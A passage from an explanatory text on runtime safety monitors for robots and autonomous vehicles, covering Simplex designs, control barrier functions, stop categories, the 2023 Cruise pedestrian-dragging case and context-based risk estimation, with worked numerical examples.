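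Musau and colleagues instead compute a smaller set while driving, on a one-tenth-scale racing car. Their monitor uses the main controller's current command to compute everywhere the car could be over a short horizon. If that region overlaps an obstacle or the region another car could reach, the backup controller takes over. The horizon has to be long enough for the backup to act. For a car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 5 m/s², a monitor with a horizon shorter than 1 s would detect a wall too late, even if the brakes responded instantly. The method also assumes that the other car keeps its speed and direction, so the guarantee does not hold if that car suddenly brakes or swerves.

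Another option, described in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), is for engineers to measure in advance how well a backup controller recovers, and for the monitor to use the results to build a safe region for the current situation. The vehicle stayed within 1 m of its path, and the backup took over about once per run, for 1.05 s at most. A check took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst. Both fit within the 50 ms control period, but a safety case has to allow for the worst-case time, which is almost 150 times the average.

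The result of a slow computation also describes a state that the vehicle has already left. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) therefore calculates in advance how long each safety result stays valid and provides a fallback in case the next one is late. For example, the car is travelling at 10 m/s and is now 20 m from the wall. If the main controller might accelerate at 3 m/s², the brakes must respond within 0.57 s. They take 0.2 s to respond, which leaves 0.37 s to finish a new check.

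### Control barrier functions

A switch between two controllers can make for a jerky ride. Near the edge it may flip back and forth, which Hobbs and colleagues call chatter. Control barrier functions avoid this by correcting the main controller's command gradually. Engineers choose a function h that is positive inside the safety envelope and zero at its edge. They then permit only commands that satisfy

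dh/dt ≥ −k h

where k is a positive constant. The closer the machine gets to the edge, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

For the car at the wall with instant brakes, h = d − v²/(2a). If u is the commanded acceleration, h changes at the rate −v − vu/a, so the condition becomes

u ≤ a(k h/v − 1)

With v = 10 m/s, a = 5 m/s² and k = 1 per second, the car may accelerate at up to 3 m/s² when it is 26 m from the wall. At 20 m it may no longer accelerate. It has to brake at 4 m/s² at 12 m, and at the full 5 m/s² at 10 m. A Simplex switch would not have intervened until 10 m. Raising k to 5 lets the car hold its speed until 12 m, but makes the correction more abrupt.

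In each control cycle, the computer solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the one the main controller issued. The robot-arm controllers of Parma and colleagues, described in the previous section, use the same technique.

A machine that starts inside the envelope is guaranteed to stay there if the model correctly predicts how commands change h and at least one permitted command always lies within the machine's physical limits. A car with a wall ahead and a lorry close behind may have no command that satisfies both constraints. Berrueta and colleagues add that finding a valid function h is hard for machines with more than a few variables.

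### Checking a stored backup plan

In the classic Simplex design, engineers have to verify the backup controller before use. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement by checking each backup plan during operation. One cycle works as follows:

1. The main controller proposes its next command.
2. The backup controller extends the command into a complete plan, such as steering to the roadside and stopping.
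3. The decision module simulates the plan. It checks that every state is admissible and that the plan ends in a condition that can safely last forever, such as standing still.
4. If the plan passes, the machine carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the machine carries out the next step of the last plan that passed.

A safe plan is always available because the machine starts with one in storage and the decision module replaces it only with another safe plan. This guarantee holds even if both controllers produce nonsense, but it requires a correct decision module and an accurate model of the machine. If the model includes disturbances, the module has to compute a reachable set, meaning all the states the machine could end up in, rather than run a single simulation. This computation took about 2 ms for seven simulated robots on a laptop.

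Mehmood and colleagues then had 12 simulated robots cross a circle at the same time. The decision module rejected ten proposals, and all the robots reached their targets. The smallest gap between any two robots was 1.724 units, just above the required 1.7. In another test, three simulated F-16 fighters flew towards the same point under a neural collision-avoidance system, and two of them came within 175 ft of each other. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 ft, the smallest gap was 1,602 ft.

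The stored plan can also reduce needless detours. In simulations with four aircraft, the neural system alone was safe but kept them at least 5,342 ft apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 ft apart and stay closer to their intended routes. The monitor predicted the flights with the same kind of model used to simulate them, so these tests could not show how it performs when the model is wrong.

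### A safe following distance on the road

A car in traffic usually follows another vehicle, which also needs some distance to stop. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, accounts for this. Its minimum following distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + a_acc ρ)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)

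or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a_acc. Afterwards it brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at b_max at most. The first three terms are the same as in the formula for the wall. The last term subtracts the distance that the front car covers before it stops.

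Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 m before it brakes and 57.8 m while braking. The front car needs 25 m to stop. The minimum gap is therefore 43.2 m, which a car travelling at 20 m/s covers in 2.2 s.

The required gap depends heavily on the assumed braking. If the front car can brake at no more than 6 m/s², the gap shrinks to 34.8 m. If instead the rear car is assumed to brake at 6 m/s², it shrinks to 23.9 m. Cautious values leave enough room for other drivers to change lanes into the gap, while less cautious values make it too short when the front car has unusually good brakes or the rear car reaches a wet patch.

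As long as both cars stay within the assumed limits, a rear car that keeps this distance cannot hit the car in front. If another driver cuts in and makes the gap too short, the rear car must brake, but under the rules the driver who cut in is responsible for any resulting crash. The guarantee therefore covers only crashes that the automated car would cause, and the car can still be involved in others. Other rules cover lane changes, right of way and limited visibility.

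### Auto GCAS, a monitor in service

The US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since autumn 2014. The human pilot serves as the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the system works.

The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. It compares this path with a stored terrain map, plus a safety buffer. If the two meet, the system rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is certain to clear the ground. Because the system uses a single manoeuvre, engineers could verify it in advance, and pilots already knew it from their training.

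The designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when a component it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or select a smaller buffer for low flying. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

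To define needless interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery does not count as needless if it starts less than 1.5 s before the last moment when the aircraft could still avoid the ground, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

The Air Force declassified the video of one save, from May 2016. A student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS started its recovery at about the third call and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 ft above the ground. At that rate of descent, an aircraft loses more than 1,350 ft in 1.5 s.

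Driverless cars work under harder conditions than Auto GCAS, the Air Force system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, because they must avoid pedestrians, who move and aren't on any map, while the ground is stationary and already mapped. Auto GCAS also backs up a pilot who is nearly always awake, and test pilots trusted it more when they learned that it was 98% reliable. A monitor that is the only protection against an unverified driving system would need to be far more reliable than that.

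### Sharing information between the layers

A backup controller that has little information about the scene intervenes too often. Perception Simplex, an earlier design by several of the Synergistic Simplex researchers, pairs a learned driving system with a conventional obstacle detector that uses lidar (laser scanning). If the learned system misses an obstacle, the detector stops the car. Because the detector does not recognise lanes, it also stops the car for objects beside the road that the car would have passed safely.

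Synergistic Simplex passes the learned system's lane boundaries to the safety layer's detector. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores anything further away. Safety standards normally bar unverified information from the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues argue that lane boundaries are acceptable because the learned system does not use them to detect obstacles, so an error in the boundaries need not cause an error in its obstacle detection, or vice versa. They exclude any information that the learned obstacle detector depends on, because a single fault in shared information could make both layers miss an obstacle.

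Simulation tests of the design replayed commands recorded on an empty road, as if the learned system had missed a parked obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned system alone crashed in all ten runs, while both safety designs stopped the car every time. With the obstacle in the next lane, there were no collisions, but Perception Simplex completed only one route in ten because it braked needlessly, while Synergistic Simplex completed seven.

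The safety layer can also send information back to the planner. In a separate simulation, it sent the missed obstacle's location, and the planner steered around the obstacle in time in 29 of 39 runs.

The added link carries a risk when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. If each fault has a 50% chance of spreading along any connection, the formulas of Bansal and colleagues give a 75% probability of unsafe driving without a safety layer, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex. The official guarantee excludes this case, but glare or heavy rain could plausibly disrupt both detectors at once, because they use the same sensors and, in the tests, belonged to one trained network.

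### Taking over later

Berrueta and colleagues reduce interference by scheduling the takeover. Before the machine runs, they compute a tube, a set of states surrounding a trusted recovery path. From anywhere in the tube, the recovery controller is certain to bring the machine back towards the path at a known rate. The main controller runs without correction while its predicted course stays inside the tube, and the monitor schedules a switch to the recovery controller for before the predicted exit. If the machine reaches the tube's boundary earlier than predicted, the monitor switches immediately.

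In 20 simulated drone flights past obstacles of uncertain size, this method avoided every collision. The drone arrived 22.5% sooner on average than with a barrier-function filter that used the same recovery controller but blended its commands with the main controller's. In seven flights the drone reached the boundary before the planned switch, but it recovered each time. Berrueta and colleagues also ran the method on a full-size driverless racing car in the rain, where it repeatedly recovered the car from an aggressive line at the limit of its grip.

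A conformal recovery deadline uses statistics to delay the takeover. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin for new predictions. Suppose a monitor estimates how many seconds remain before the backup must act, and engineers compare its estimates with the true deadlines in 99 recorded runs. They rank the runs by how much the monitor overestimated the time, from least to most, and take the 95th value, say 0.3 s. If the monitor subtracts 0.3 s from every new estimate, its deadline will be too late in at most 5% of new runs. A worst-case calculation might have required a margin of 0.8 s, so the main controller keeps control half a second longer.

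This reasoning requires the new runs to resemble the recorded ones, so some learned safety filters continuously adjust their margin based on their measured errors. With n recorded runs, the method also cannot guarantee a failure rate below 1 in n + 1, so guaranteeing one in a million would take 999,999 runs. A conformal deadline is better suited to reducing needless takeovers when layered over a fixed stop rule than to replacing that rule.

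### When the model or the perception is wrong

Critics of these methods object that a proof about a model doesn't guarantee safety if the real road, machine or obstacle differs from it. In drone tests by Berrueta and colleagues, a standard barrier-function filter assumed an obstacle radius of 0.30 m, smaller than any obstacle in the trials. The drone collided in all 20 flights, even though the filter enforced its constraint as designed. The filter that blended in recovery commands used the full range of possible sizes and avoided every collision. The difference came largely from the information about the obstacles, so the result is poor evidence against barrier functions in general.

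Engineers can allow for an error if they know its maximum size. Suppose the car approaching the wall can brake at only 3 m/s² on a wet road instead of 5 m/s². If the monitor still switches at 10 m, the car hits the wall at 6.3 m/s. A monitor designed for the wet road switches at 16.7 m, which reduces performance on dry days but still guarantees that the car stops in time. Berrueta and colleagues derive a similar limit for their tube. The machine stays inside as long as, at the boundary, disturbances push it outwards no faster than the recovery controller pulls it back. In the drone tests, some gusts exceeded this limit without pushing the drone out, so the limit is somewhat cautious.

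This approach also reduces the modelling required, because the proof needs an accurate model only of the recovery. The recovery is gentler than the main controller's driving, which may use the tyres at the limit of their grip, where models are least reliable. The monitor still has to predict the main controller's course to schedule a switch in advance, but switching immediately at the boundary compensates for some errors in that prediction.

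An obstacle that the sensors miss altogether is a harder problem, because no margin around the detected obstacles accounts for it. The lidar detector in Synergistic Simplex has a partial remedy. For its conventional algorithm, researchers proved that it detects any obstacle whose height y and distance x satisfy

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b now depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 m (values for illustration), the detector is certain to find an obstacle 0.5 m high from 40 m away, but one 0.2 m high only from 10 m. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s, it can drive at up to 64 km/h and still stop for the taller obstacle. For the lower one it would have to stay below about 28 km/h. The designers have to decide how small an obstacle the guarantee should cover, and the proof assumes that the lidar itself is working.

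The design can also fail if both controllers run on one computer, because an operating system crash disables the backup along with the main controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex architecture protects only against faults in the main controller. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware.

For machines that operate among people, the most restrictive assumption in Synergistic Simplex is that obstacles stand still. Bansal and colleagues point out that the guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away, as on a motorway with separated carriageways, but crossing traffic remains an open problem. A car at 10 m/s with the delays in the last row of the table needs about 2.5 s to stop. In that time, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4 m, more than the width of a typical lane. A monitor that assumed any pedestrian might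 step into the road would have to slow the car beside almost any occupied pavement. To avoid this, designers have to assume that most people will stay on the kerb, and the guarantee then doesn't cover anyone who steps off unexpectedly.

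## What the machine does once the rule has fired

A wheeled robot in an open corridor is usually safest when it stands still, but other machines can become more dangerous when they stop. A humanoid falls over if a stop rule cuts its power. If the centre of mass of a 35 kg model drops by 0.6 m, the fall releases about 206 joules, more than twice the energy of the 170 kg hospital robot at 1 m/s. A drone whose motors stop at a height of 20 m hits the ground two seconds later at about 70 km/h. A car that stops may block a lane that an ambulance needs, or come to rest on a person it has knocked down.

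Factory robots can have similar problems. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) warns in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping an action midway can create new risks. For example, an arm might halt while holding a hot casting above a walkway. Engineers therefore have to plan an exit from each stage of a task. Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the plan by withdrawing, at random moments, the robot's permission to act and comparing its behaviour with the approved exit.

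### Three ways to stop

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, explains that machinery standards classify stops by how the machine slows down and whether its motors keep power. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Category | How the machine comes to rest | Motor power afterwards | Where it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The power goes off at once, and brakes or friction end the motion | Off | Faulty motor control, or a machine that rests safely without power |
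| 1 | The motors slow the machine, then the power goes off | Off | Heavy or fast machines that need a controlled path |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine and then hold it still | On | Short interruptions, or a machine that needs power to stay up |

A category 0 stop works even if faulty software is commanding full speed, because it relies on few parts. However, nothing steers the machine while it slows down, so an arm may leave its planned path or drop what it is holding.

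Category 1 avoids this as long as the motors can brake. Suppose a cart without mechanical brakes is rolling at 1 m/s. With the power off, friction slows it at 0.3 m/s², and it stops in 1.7 m. If its motors brake at 1 m/s², it stops in 0.5 m. Designers usually add a timer that cuts the power even if the machine is still moving. If the motors fail to brake and the cart continues at 1 m/s until the timer cuts the power after 1.5 s, it rolls 3.2 m in total, almost twice as far as with an immediate power cut.

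A category 2 stop leaves the machine powered so that work can resume quickly, but a fault could set it moving again. A separate safety function therefore monitors the machine and cuts the power if it detects movement. On a humanoid, cutting the power would cause a fall.

A protective stop, which a safety function triggers automatically, may use category 2, but an emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button, has to use category 0 or 1, both of which cut the power. To avoid falling, a humanoid would have to sit or kneel before the power goes off, or hang from a support.

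### Retreating, yielding and falling

Retreat suits a machine that can see the space behind it and move faster than the hazard. Many machines can do neither. *Programming for Reliability and Safety in Robotics* (Rizwan, 2024) describes experiments with a wheeled base that drives at up to 1.5 m/s forwards but only 0.3 m/s backwards. Such a robot can back out of a doorway or off a ramp, but a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s would gain 1.3 m on it every second.

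Rizwan wrote two rules for slopes. If the robot tilts more than 10 degrees for 4 s while moving, it increases its motor torque, and if it tilts more than 20 degrees, it slows down and backs away. In one trial the robot drove up a gentle slope into a room and picked up a block, a task it might have abandoned under a rule that stopped it at every unexpected tilt. The 4 s wait filters out brief jolts, but a robot moving at 0.5 m/s would climb 2 m of a dangerously steep ramp before it responded.

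Engineers can also have a slow AI model choose retreat goals in advance, as in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*.

Yielding suits a robot that is already touching something, because holding its position would keep up the pressure. Rizwan's robot arm sometimes estimated a table's height wrongly and began to oscillate when it touched the surface. Once the force had been too high for 3 s, a rule made the joints less stiff and then retracted the arm. That delay is acceptable for a table but far too long for a trapped hand. Yielding can be dangerous when the arm is carrying something. If the controller cancels only the arm's own weight, a 5 kg part pulls the limp arm down with a force of about 49 N.

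A controlled fall is the last resort for a legged robot that can no longer recover its balance. SafeFall (Wang et al., 2025) switches control to a protective program once a fall is unavoidable. A fall that spares the robot's head and joints may still injure someone, so a humanoid working among people would also need to account for where they are.

### Withdrawing from touch while balancing

When an arm bolted to a table hits something, a reflex can take over all its joints. A humanoid must keep its balance program running, so ReflexArc, the humanoid reflex system of Wang and colleagues, runs the reflex and the balance program at the same time. The balance program is a policy, here a neural network that turns sensor readings into joint commands 50 times a second. A reflex that went through the policy could wait up to 20 ms for the next update. The policy also learned in training to resist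 sudden disturbances, so it would tend to undo the reflex's withdrawal.

The system works in four steps:

1. Fabric patches on the wrists, elbows, knees, chest, back and feet measure pressure 300 times a second. Each patch has 128 sensing points. An impact raises the readings of a compact group of neighbouring points, while vibration affects scattered ones. The software locates the impact within 5 ms.
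2. A solver calculates a new pose for all 29 joints in less than 4 ms. The pose moves the struck part away from the contact, keeps the supporting feet in place, and limits any sideways shift in the robot's centre of mass.
3. The command goes straight to the motors, which receive it within 10 ms of the impact.
4. The software hides the reflex from the policy. It subtracts the reflex movement from the joint positions that the policy receives, and adds the movement back to the policy's commands.

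Suppose the policy is holding an elbow at 90 degrees and the reflex bends it to 110. The policy still receives a reading of 90 degrees, so it has nothing to correct and commands 90 again. The software changes this command to 110 before it reaches the motor. The policy also receives a separate contact signal, which it uses over the next few seconds to walk the robot away.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of reacting faster by having a Unitree G1 humanoid swing its arm down onto a box. They compared the reflex with an identical one that started 20 ms later. The faster reflex reduced the first force peak by 34%, from 21.64 to 14.25 N, and the impulse (the force added up over the time of contact) by 53%, from 0.2632 to 0.1225 N s. The comparison isolates the benefit of starting 20 ms sooner, but doesn't show how much the reflex helps compared with having none. The forces were small, and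 a box is a poor substitute for a person, who can move and has soft tissue.

Further trials removed parts of the system. When the software no longer hid the reflex, the struck part stayed an average of 6.7 cm from the obstacle instead of 11.1 cm, and the impulse over the first 100 ms rose from 3.42 to 4.22 N s. When the policy was trained without reflexes, the robot's survival rate fell from 99.2% to 82.0%. Even the complete system hit the same obstacle again in 59% of trials. The patches cover only the parts most likely to collide, so an impact anywhere else triggers no reflex.

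### Leaving the recovery to the planner

According to Rizwan and colleagues, conventional safety systems often prevent robots from finishing their tasks because they shut down at every violation. In their Reflex-Plan system (2025), the monitor carries out the immediate response and then informs the high-level planner, which chooses how to recover. The planner can work more slowly because the robot is already in a safe state.

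Reflex-Plan was tested in a mock hospital, using a robot arm on a mobile base. The monitor responded quickly because it didn't have to wait for the planner. Leaving recovery to the planner reduced failures and let the robot continue without outside help.

In *Enhancing robot autonomy*, Rizwan describes a medicine-delivery robot that met four hazards under a similar division of work:

| Monitor's response | Planner's response | Delivery |
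| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow down | None | Completed |
| Stop and go back | Found no alternative | Failed |
| Stop and go back | Took a longer route | Completed |
| Retract and switch controller | None | Completed |

The planner saved one delivery, and the monitor's response alone was enough for two others. Four hazards are too few to estimate how often a planner would help in a working hospital, where one blocked corridor may leave no other route.

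Recovery also creates a conflict over which program controls the motors. With ROSSMARie, Rizwan's language for safety rules, several programs at first sent contradictory commands at the same time, and the robot moved erratically. Rizwan then sent all commands through a filter that can block a command or lower the commanded speed if a safety rule applies.

The filter can't protect a person whom the sensors have missed, so a planned recovery can be more dangerous than staying put.

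### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

The usual recovery for a driverless car that can't continue is to reach a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, which defines terms for automated driving, describes this as a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, it need not be the state with the least risk.

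Pulling over suits a car that can still steer, can see a clear path to the kerb and has not hit anyone. A car that has lost its view of the road may have to stop in its lane. If many cars do this at once, they can block streets, as Waymo's cars did during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025.

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. Koopman, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed what happened from two reports Cruise commissioned, one by a law firm and one by engineers.

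| Time from impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −2.9 s | A human-driven Nissan in the next lane hits the pedestrian at 35 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane about 6.6 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The taxi's computer issues steering and braking commands |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over with her underneath |
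| Within 5 s | Remote assistants connect to its cameras and microphones |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a mode that gradually slows the taxi |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good |

The fast layer responded late. The engineers found that braking when she entered the lane would have avoided the collision. The stopping formula gives the same answer. The taxi was travelling at 8.2 m/s and, with a latency of 0.2 s and a deceleration of 8 m/s², would have needed 5.9 m to stop.

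The taxi then dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h, making her injuries worse. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the software either pulled over or stayed still after a collision, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. Here it misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact and pulled over.

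Several problems contributed to this error. The taxi's body partly blocked its lidar's view of the pedestrian during the impact, and a mapping error helped start the second movement. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them as part of a person. The taxi stopped because a wheel was slipping, and otherwise it might have dragged her as far as 30 m.

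Koopman argues that after a collision, a car should briefly wait for remote help and should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. The taxi's remote assistants connected within about 3 s of its first stop. A short wait would have let them see the scene before it moved again, although they would have needed a little longer to understand it and respond.

Cruise taxis had previously blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews, and Koopman suggests that the resulting criticism may have influenced the decision to make them clear the lane quickly. But waiting a few seconds is the better choice, even if most collisions leave nobody under the car, because it adds little to a traffic jam, while moving a car with someone underneath can kill them.

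Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that, with the update, the taxi would have stayed still. The company estimated that the old software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a week could have one such collision every ten weeks to two years.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. According to the law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) made public, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials on 3 October. Cruise played or tried to play the full video at those meetings, but it did not point out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly.

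### Who may clear a stop

*Physical AI* distinguishes three steps: removing the immediate danger, restoring the conditions for the task, and resuming the task. The Cruise taxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, too soon for anyone to check whether the danger had passed.

Releasing the emergency stop button on a factory machine must not restart the machine, only allow someone to restart it with a separate command. A manual reset after a protective stop works similarly. The reset button should be outside the danger zone, where the operator can see that nobody is inside.

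Whether a machine may restart by itself depends largely on what its sensor covers. A light curtain detects a person only while they are crossing it. Once they have walked through, the beams are clear again even though the person is standing next to the robot. An automatic restart could then injure them, so the humanoid cell described by Ding and colleagues requires a manual acknowledgement. A scanner that covers the whole area within the robot's reach continues to detect the person, so a clear reading means the area is probably empty. ISO/TS 15066 permits automatic resumption after this kind of stop under defined conditions.

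In DeROS, a safety language, a motor stop lasts until an operator resets it. ROSSMARie, which Rizwan based on DeROS, instead keeps checking for the hazard and resumes the task when the hazard is gone. For example, the robot slows down and lets its arm go limp while a person is near, then returns to work after the person leaves.

This saves time, but a sensor can lose track of someone who is still there. The Cruise taxi last classified the pedestrian correctly 0.3 s before it hit her, and did not recognise her while she was underneath. A rule that required five seconds without a recognised pedestrian would have let the taxi move. To avoid this kind of error, the machine needs evidence that the person has left, which a longer wait doesn't provide.

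Letting a robot restart automatically has other risks. Someone may think a stopped robot is switched off and reach into it. The original problem may also remain, since restarting the software does not free a trapped hand or pick up a dropped load. A robot that repeatedly stops and restarts can hit the same person several times.

Requiring a human signal helps only if the signal is unambiguous. Škerlj and Haddadin treat a 10 N push as permission to recover, but a person trying to get free could easily push that hard, and force alone would not distinguish permission from an attempt to escape. A button away from the arm would be slower to use but harder to press by accident.

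Remote staff are better placed to approve a restart than to trigger a stop. At 30 km/h, a car travels about 40 m in the five seconds it may take to connect to an operator, but a stopped car can usually wait. *Physical AI* adds that a robot needs a safe way to wait whenever human help could arrive too late. For example, a drone may have to land before anyone answers.

People can also misjudge the situation. About 20 minutes after the San Francisco collision, Cruise's incident team rated it as minor, based on information from the remote assistants, even though the assistants had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet. Emergency crews at the scene had already used the car's communication link to ask that it stay where it was. People next to a stopped machine need a way like this to block a restart, because they may know something its sensors and remote staff have missed.

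Clearing each stop by hand takes staff time. If 20 hospital robots each stop five times a day and every reset takes three minutes, staff spend five hours a day on resets. With that workload, they may start to press the reset button without looking. If robots could resume automatically after simple distance stops, as long as their sensors still cover the whole area, staff would have more time to check them after a contact, a fault or a lost track.

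## How the slow layer estimates risk from context

A robot that slows down before anyone steps in front of it makes fewer stops that staff have to clear. To slow down that early, it has to estimate the danger while the floor ahead is still empty, using evidence from its surroundings and its own condition. The table shows how this might work for the hospital corridor robot, with made-up speeds and distances.

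| Input | What the robot detects | Change in risk posture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Place | The children's ward is less than 10 m away | Speed limit falls from 1 to 0.5 m/s |
| Time | Visiting hours have begun | The lower limit covers the whole corridor |
| People | A patient with a walking frame is ahead | Distance to people rises from 1 to 2 m |
| Weather | Visitors have brought in rain, and the floor is wet | Speed limit falls, because braking takes longer |
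| Sensor health | A camera lens is dirty | The robot may not enter crowded areas |
| Unfamiliar conditions | Camera images differ from the training images | The stop rule triggers at a greater distance |

Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) divide the estimate into two parts in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, an overview from the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE. Dynamic risk assessment covers how likely and how severe harm would be in the current situation. Dynamic capability assessment covers how well the machine can currently prevent that harm. Weak brakes, for example, matter far more outside the ward than in an empty storeroom.

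For the capability part, the institute developed conditional safety certificates. Before release, engineers specify what the machine can guarantee under each set of conditions, and a simple program checks which conditions hold during operation. The corridor robot's certificate might guarantee a stop within 0.6 m on a dry floor and within 1.1 m on a wet one. Without the certificate, the robot would always have to allow 1.1 m for stopping.

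Some monitors sort risk into a few levels. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026), a monitor for people and robots working together, rates each moment as safe, warning, danger or emergency, then selects an action. *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach* (Katranis, Plahl and colleagues, 2025) estimates risk from distance, speed and the direction of the worker's head, which matters because someone facing away may not notice the robot's arm.

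### Checking the operating conditions

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers designed a machine to work. A monitor can check it in four steps:

1. Engineers express the conditions as limits on things the machine can measure, such as location, time, visibility and rainfall.
2. During operation, the monitor estimates the current value of each.
3. It compares the values with the limits.
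4. If a value is outside its limit, the machine restricts what it does or moves to a minimal risk condition.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) applies this to driverless trucks that travel between freight hubs, using heavy snowfall as an example. The safety argument needs evidence that the truck classifies the weather correctly, recognises that it has left its approved conditions, and then manoeuvres to a safe stop. One figure to track in service is how often the truck fails to detect snowfall, because a truck that misses it may keep far too short a distance for the slippery road.

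*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitors that detect an approaching limit and restrict what the vehicle does while normal driving is still safe. For example, a truck that slows as the snow thickens has time to reach a lay-by, which reduces the risk that it will have to stop on the motorway.

A system can be safe outside its approved conditions and unsafe within them. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, point out that checking these conditions can miss failures of a learned model inside the permitted range. Engineers often use a learned model because they cannot fully specify the task. For example, they can set a visibility limit in metres, but they cannot write a limit that covers only images in which the model will recognise a child.

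### Dynamic risk assessment

The corridor outside the ward meets the robot's operating conditions both at three in the morning and at visiting time, but the risk differs. In 2020, Reich and Trapp proposed SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment), a method for estimating such differences. Most earlier methods predicted what others would do from their current movement. SINADRA also considers what might cause them to change their behaviour. For example, a red light further ahead makes it likely that a driver will brake, several seconds before the car's speed shows it.

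A version of the software for driverless cars works in four steps:

1. It identifies the type of situation, such as following another car.
2. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, estimates how likely each possible behaviour is.
3. The software generates the paths that other road users might take, weighted by those probabilities.
4. It rates the risk of the car's own planned behaviour against these paths.

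Factories could use such estimates to avoid needless stops. Many mobile robots stop whenever their path crosses a zone around a worker that is sized for the worst case, according to *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (2022). In a project with Hitachi, Fraunhofer IESE replaced the worst-case assumption with models of risk and capability, and predicted that the robots' journeys would take 20% less time. The prediction covers only situations where people and robots move in similar directions, and a worst-case rule is probably most wasteful in those situations.

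*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) feeds weather, road type and speed into a Bayesian network, which calculates a confidence value for a simulated self-parking car. *ReSonAte* (2021) starts from bow-tie diagrams, which link threats to accidents and show the safeguards between them. During operation, it updates its estimates of how often each threat occurs and how well each safeguard works. In a driving simulator, its estimates of collision likelihood correlated strongly with actual collisions.

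A strong correlation shows that the monitor ranks situations well, but its numbers could still be ten times too low throughout. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) therefore defines a stricter property. If M\*(τ) is the risk an ideal monitor would calculate from a series of observations τ, and M(τ) is the real monitor's estimate, the monitor is cautious if

M\*(τ) ≤ M(τ)

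for every possible series. Even the ideal monitor can be wrong, because the sensors may not show everything that matters. The definition also sets no upper limit. A monitor that always reports a risk of 100% is cautious, but a robot that obeyed it would never leave its charging station.

### A worked risk update

Suppose the corridor robot is approaching the ward door, and its slow layer has to estimate the chance that a child runs out within the next five seconds. The figures here are invented. The chance that a child is close behind the door is 10% at visiting time and 1% at night. If a child is there, the chance that they run out within five seconds is 20%. So before the robot listens for anything, the chance of a child running out is 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% at visiting time and 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.2% at night.

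The robot's microphone now picks up a child's voice. It does so in 60% of cases when a child is behind the door, and in 10% when there is none, because voices carry from other rooms. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that a child is there:

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%

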